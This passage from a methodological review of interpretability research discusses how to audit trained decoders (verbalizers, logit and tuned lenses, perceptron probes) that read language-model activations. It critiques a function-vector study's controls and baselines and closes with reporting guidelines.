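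Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information is useful to an auditor but contributes little to reconstruction, so other text gradually displaces it. If that is right, variance explained is a poor guide to when to stop training, and a held-out test that resembles the planned audit would be better.

### Adapting the checks

The text-only baseline applies directly to decoders that answer in sentences, provided the baseline model gets the same fine-tuning and number of attempts as the verbalizer. When the verbalizer is given a single activation, the baseline model should receive the text up to that activation's position.

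Tests with invented facts also carry over, but they need to cover four cases: only the target has learned the facts, only the verbalizer has, both have, or neither has. Accuracy should depend on whether the target has learned the facts. If it depends mostly on whether the verbalizer has, the verbalizer is supplying the answers. Researchers should first use a linear probe to check that the facts can be read from the activations, since otherwise a score of zero means little.

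Shuffling activations is an easy way to test any verbalizer. Answers should get worse when they are based on the description of a different activation. Lek and colleagues use pairs of near-identical texts, which makes the test stricter because a description that only gets the topic right is no longer enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a related comparison to set up their verbalizers, choosing the injection strength that gave the largest gap in training loss between correct and randomized pairs.

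Freezing the reconstructor before training the verbalizer prevents the two from developing a private code, because only the verbalizer is still learning. The oracle lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes for Claude Haiku 4.5, uses this approach. Its reconstructor first learns to turn a given phrase into a vector that distinguishes contexts where the model is about to say that phrase from contexts where it isn't. The reconstructor then stays fixed while the verbalizer learns to propose short phrases whose vectors, added together with non-negative weights, come close to the activation.

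The oracle lens explained 31 percent of the variance. This figure isn't directly comparable with the autoencoders' 0.6 to 0.8, because the oracle lens first rescales the activations so that every direction counts equally. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the lens confabulates less, but they don't report a rate. A verbalizer could still learn to exploit mistakes in a frozen reconstructor, so it makes sense to score its phrases with a second reconstructor that wasn't used in training.

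Other checks need larger changes to work with these decoders. A language model used as a decoder can memorize a random answer for nearly every word, so a standard control task would give low selectivity regardless of what the activations contain. Testing on held-out facts is more useful. As with any other pretrained decoder, codelengths from activations need to be compared with codelengths from text input.

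To score a random-model baseline, the experimenter can train a verbalizer on the untrained network's activations and ask it the same questions about the trained model's behavior. Variance explained can't serve as the score, because the reconstructor has to recover different vectors for the trained and untrained networks.

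## A worked audit of a nonlinear decoder

Nadaf's 2026 study is a good case to audit because it includes three decoders applied to the same activations, a control task, and published scores for every model and task. The scores are detailed enough to show where some of its conclusions are stronger than the evidence supports.

The study is about function vectors. A function vector is the average difference between a model's activations on prompts with examples of a task and on prompts without them. Adding it to the activation on a new prompt can make the model do the task without examples.

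Nadaf extracted function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering with the function vector worked, but the logit lens could not find the answer. The logit lens counted as failing if, at every layer, the right token was in its top ten on fewer than 10 percent of prompts. In the most striking case, capitals in the base Llama, steering reached 88 percent with the best prompt wording, while the logit lens reached 5.6 percent. The question was whether the activation contained the answer in some other form.

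### Checking the logit lens first

The logit lens read activations from prompts without the function vector, and on those prompts Llama named the right capital only 8 percent of the time. The lens scored highest, at 5.6 percent, on the last layer, where its reading is the model's output. So the low score mainly means that the model was not about to name the capital. If the model retrieves the capital only after the function vector is added, we have no reason to expect the capital in the activation beforehand.

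Nadaf also ran the lens with the function vector in place. The capital still reached the top ten on at most 7.8 percent of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 88 percent steering accuracy. If the steered model's next token were the capital, the logit lens at the last layer would have to rank it first. The steering score accepted an answer anywhere in five generated tokens, so the model may usually have written something else before the capital. Or the lens score may have used a different token from the one the model wrote, such as "Paris" without its leading space. In either case, much of the 82-point gap could come from the scoring.

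### From a tuned lens to a perceptron

The tuned lens in this study was a weak one. It only rescales each entry of the activation and adds a constant, and it learns to match the final-layer activation. It closed 1 of 14 gaps, raising first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7 to 12.8 percent. (There are 14 gaps here and 10 elsewhere, apparently because the two counts score a sentiment task differently.)

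Failure with this lens is weaker evidence that the content is absent than failure with a lens that can also rotate the activation, because this lens can't combine entries and so will miss content stored along other directions. Nadaf argues the opposite, that failure with this lens is "a stronger negative result".

The perceptron is much larger, with about 136 million parameters for Llama. It normalizes the activation, passes it through 1,024 hidden units, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Nadaf trained it at every other layer to predict the correct answers, using 80 percent of each task's inputs, and tested it on the rest. All eight wordings of an input stayed on the same side of the split, so the perceptron never saw a test country during training. The control used the same activations with a random answer for each input.

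A case passed if the perceptron had the right token in its top ten on at least 10 percent of test prompts and beat the control by at least 5 points. These are the ten cases, in percent, with the five that passed first:

| Task and model | Logit lens | Perceptron | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama base | 5.6 | 39.6 | 12.5 | 27.1 |
| Categories, Llama base | 2.3 | 44.1 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
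| First letters, Llama instruct | 4.7 | 49.3 | 30.9 | 18.4 |
| First letters, Gemma instruct | 8.1 | 91.2 | 34.6 | 56.6 |
| Capitals, Mistral instruct | 5.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 11.1 |
| First letters, Llama base | 0.0 | 33.1 | 30.9 | 2.2 |
| Colors, Llama base | 2.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 | −5.9 |
| Colors, Gemma instruct | 5.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | −5.2 |
| Colors, Mistral instruct | 7.1 | 88.2 | 98.5 | −10.3 |
| Synonyms, Mistral instruct | 9.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 |

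Nadaf concludes that the answer was nonlinearly encoded in the five cases that passed and that no decoder could detect it in the other five. One of the ten cases, categories in the base Llama, arguably shouldn't be included. Steering averaged only 8.5 percent there, below the study's own threshold of 10 percent, and the case qualifies only by its best wording.

### The color shortcut

The perceptron scored above 82 percent on object colors in all six models, but the control did as well or better, with 88 to 99 percent. Without the control, the perceptron's score would have looked like a clear success. The task has only about eight colors, and the score counts a hit anywhere in the top ten, so a decoder that lists every color it has seen, whatever the object, will nearly always be right.

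The control gave good reason to reject the positive claim, but Nadaf then treats the color results as strong evidence that no decoder can recover the colors. The test couldn't have shown that one can. In three of the six models the control scored above 95 percent, so even a perfect decoder would have missed the required margin of 5 points. In four models the perceptron scored 88.2 percent, or 15 of the 17 test objects, which would happen if the other two had colors that never occurred in training. The logit lens, with no training, found colors on 73 percent of prompts in the base Gemma. Scoring only the top answer would have made the perceptron's test informative.

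Because the test inputs are all new, this control measures guessing from answer frequencies, not memorization. Nadaf describes it both as a shuffle, which would preserve those frequencies, and as a uniform draw from the set of answers, which might not. A list of the ten most common training answers would be a simpler baseline.

### Answers the perceptron could not give

On both Gemma models, the perceptron scored 0 percent on capitals, plurals, past tenses and Spanish translations. The logit lens scored 31 to 93 percent on the same tasks, so the activations did contain answers that the perceptron missed.

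The likely reason is that the perceptron doesn't use the model's unembedding, so it had almost no chance of returning a token that was never an answer in training. Nearly every country has its own capital, so most of the capitals in the test were never answers in training. Tasks where many inputs share an answer, such as categories and first letters, don't have this problem, and they have the highest selectivities.

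This changes how to read several of the ten cases. The failure on synonyms in Mistral is not evidence that the activation lacks them. In the base Llama, the 39.6 percent on capitals probably comes from capitals that share their first token, such as San José and San Salvador. The perceptron could have learned to associate countries in Central America with "San" without identifying their capitals.

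Training was also very short. Each perceptron made 30 passes over its data, with all the data in a single batch, so its weights were updated only 30 times. *Internal Planning in Language Models* treats its perceptrons' scores as an upper bound on what linear probes could extract, but this is only safe if training finds the best perceptron, which it clearly didn't here.

The test sets are also small. With 18 test countries, each country accounts for 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, more than the required margin over the control. In Mistral, the perceptron was right on 17 of 144 prompts and the control on one. That difference of 16 prompts is as many as two countries contribute, and it comes from the best of 16 layers.

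Even if the perceptron clearly passed, that wouldn't show nonlinear encoding, because the study has no linear decoder trained on the same answers. The perceptron differs from the logit lens in both nonlinearity and training, and either could explain its higher score.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from a similar comparison. On geography questions in Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens was right on 28 percent of prompts at its best layer, and a perceptron was right on 100 percent. Billa attributes the difference to nonlinear encoding. But the model itself answered only 60.1 percent correctly, so the perceptron gave the right answer on many prompts where the model did not. At layer 22, an affine tuned lens raised accuracy from 26 to 70 percent, so much of the gap there closes without any nonlinearity.

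### What the function-vector study leaves open

Nadaf did not train the perceptrons on a randomly initialized model. The omission matters most for capitals in the base Llama, where the best layer was layer 2 of 32. Nadaf takes this to mean that the link from country to capital is in the activation from the earliest layers onward. A network with trained embeddings and random layers might give the same result, since the perceptron may need little more than the country's name. This baseline would have added little compute, since extracting the activations and training the perceptrons took 58 minutes on one GPU, against about 200 GPU-hours for the main study.

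The study also reports no codelength, so we can't tell how many examples the perceptrons needed before they began to generalize. It didn't test what the later layers can do with the unsteered activation alone. The steering results don't show this, because the later layers can still read the country from its own position in the prompt.

The study intervened on the models with function vectors, but not with whatever the perceptrons read. It therefore has no evidence for its suggestion that function vectors work through the same nonlinear content the perceptrons decoded. The study leaves open whether the activations in the five passing cases held the answer or only the input, and whether those in the other five lacked the answer.

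### An audit in order of cost

The same checks work better as a sequence, from cheap to expensive, with an affine lens alongside the nonlinear one at every step. Suppose someone has trained a perceptron at layer 16 of a 32-layer model to predict the token after next. It feeds the model's frozen unembedding, and its target is the model's own output. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Check | Nonlinear lens | Affine lens |
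|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fresh text | 42% | 34% |
| Best activation-free baseline | 27% | 27% |
| Control accuracy, out of a possible 20% | 18% | 11% |
| Random-model accuracy | 33% | 28% |
| Online codelength, bits per token | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Later-layer accuracy | 36% | 36% |
| Swaps that changed the model's output to match | 37% | 47% |

A useful first check is whether the logit lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer. This takes almost no work and would have exposed the puzzle in the function-vector results. Billa found that logit-lens accuracy fell to 0.2 percent at the last layer of a Qwen model and attributed this to a mismatch in normalization. But the last layer is the one place where the model's final normalization should fit, so a score near zero there suggests an error in the code.

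The activation-free baseline is a table that predicts from the last three tokens. It reaches 27 percent, so at most 15 of the nonlinear lens's 42 points are a gain over it. Gains in real studies can be smaller. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tests whether activations reveal which of an AI agent's tool calls depend on earlier ones. A decoder given only surface features, such as overlapping text, scored 0.830, where guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect. A decoder given activations instead scored 0.039 higher.

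The control task needs a second lens but no new activations. It assigns each current token the continuations of a different token, and a perfect lookup table of these would score 20 percent. The nonlinear lens scores 18 percent, so it can memorize nearly the whole table, which is a reason to test it on current tokens left out of training. If its accuracy drops from 42 percent to 38 percent on those tokens, memorized continuations explain only a small part of its score.

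The random-model baseline requires collecting new activations and training a new lens on them. With trained embeddings and random layers, the nonlinear lens still reaches 33 percent. It can therefore get 6 of its 15 points over the table from prompt information that survives the random layers, which leaves 9 points as evidence that the trained layers learned something. The affine lens scores 6 points higher on the trained model than on the random one, so it already provides most of that evidence.

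Codelengths come after these two because they are most useful when every lens has one. Suppose the table takes 5.9 bits per token and the nonlinear lens on the random model takes 5.7. Both lenses on the trained model take clearly fewer, but the nonlinear lens, which leads by 8 points in accuracy, leads by only 0.1 bits in codelength. It must have needed many examples to gain its lead in accuracy, as we would expect if it were learning to do some of the computation itself. A nonlinear code in the model could also take many examples to learn, so this result only raises the suspicion that the lens is supplying content.

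For the later-layer test, the experimenter moves the activation into a learned prompt and lets the model write both tokens itself. The model gets the second token right 36 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent without the transplant. Comparing results on the same positions is more informative than this total. Suppose that out of every 100 positions, both lenses are right on 31 and only the nonlinear lens is right on another 11. The later layers produce the right token on 27 of the 31, but on only 2 of the 11.

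Interventions take the most work. The experimenter repeats the swaps that Belrose and colleagues made, along the ten directions that most influence each lens. On the 31 shared positions, the model's later token changes to match the swap 48 percent of the time. On the 11 positions that only the nonlinear lens gets right, it does so 5 percent of the time. Swapping ten random directions produces a match 2 percent of the time.

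The lens in this example reads content that the model uses, but its advantage over the affine lens seems to come from content the decoder supplies. It would make sense to repeat the last two checks on positions where the three-token table is wrong, since the other positions provide little evidence about what the layers computed.

*Where's the Plan?* shows how much the intervention can matter. It trained linear probes on the line break between the two lines of a rhyming couplet to predict the rhyme word about eight tokens later. The probes did well in large models from three families. The experimenters then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63 percent of the completions switched to the new rhyme, though the uncertainty range is 48 to 78 percent because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Almost none switched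 in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though a probe could read it at the line break.

### What each pattern of results permits

No single score in the audit settles where the content came from, but some combinations support fairly specific claims:

| Pattern | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| No better than the best activation-free baseline | No evidence that the lens reads anything more than the baseline has |
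| Real and control scores both near the ceiling | None, because the test can't separate them |
| High control accuracy, and the real score collapses on held-out tokens | Supplied by the decoder from memory |
| Trained and random models score about the same | Recoverable from the prompt, with no evidence that the layers learned it |
| Logit lens fails, but a trained affine lens beats all baselines | Present, but not in the form the unembedding reads |
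| Only the nonlinear lens succeeds, and the later layers and swaps fail | Computable from the activation, and probably supplied by the decoder |
| Only the nonlinear lens succeeds among the lenses, but the later layers and swaps succeed too | Present but not in easily read form, or not yet computed from its parts |
| Affine lens succeeds, but swaps have no effect | Readable, but not shown to be used here |
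| Affine lens, later layers and swaps all succeed | Readable and used at this layer, on text like the test set |
| Every decoder fails | Not found by these decoders |

The seventh pattern is the hardest to interpret. For example, the exclusive-or lens would pass every check in that row if the later layers also compute the exclusive-or. Reading the next few layers with an affine lens can help, because that lens should be able to read the answer easily once the model has computed it.

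Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, would let a probing study say that a property "is decodable from" a layer, but not that the model "encodes" or "represents" it. Barez and colleagues accept "encoded" based on a probe. The stricter wording seems better for lenses, especially if it names the decoder, as in "decodable by a perceptron with 1,024 hidden units", so that readers know how the property was recovered.

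Joshi and colleagues had language models grade 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5 percent used stronger wording than the papers' methods supported. A more lenient count gave 47 percent. The graders agreed only moderately with one another, so these figures are rough.

### What a report should state

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines for this reason, though they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of a good study. For a trained lens, readers need at least the following:

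- The model, layer and token position, and any rule for choosing test cases. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, for instance, followed Pal and colleagues in keeping only cases the model had predicted correctly, and required this for both the article and the word after it.
- The decoder's form, size, starting weights, target and number of weight updates, and whether it uses the model's unembedding.
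- How the training and test data differ, and how many distinct test items there are. Eight wordings of one country are not eight independent tests.
- The raw scores of the lens, an affine lens, the activation-free baselines, the control and the random model, as well as the differences between them.
- What the control's random answers belong to, how often each answer occurs, and the highest score the control could reach. Jiang used ten shuffles across three model seeds, which also shows how much control scores vary.
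- Which weights in the random model are random, and whether its lens trained until the loss stopped falling.
- For a codelength, the type of code, the block sizes, and the decoder's share of the bits.
- For a transplant, the prompt, any true tokens the model received, and the score without the transplant.
- For an intervention, what changed, at which positions, and what an equally large random change did.
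- Results at every layer and across several seeds and data splits, as Barez and colleagues also recommend, with the best layer chosen on data outside the test set.
- The cases where the lens failed, including any where a simpler decoder succeeded. The zeros on Gemma were the clearest sign of a problem with the perceptron, and they are visible only because Nadaf published all 72 results.
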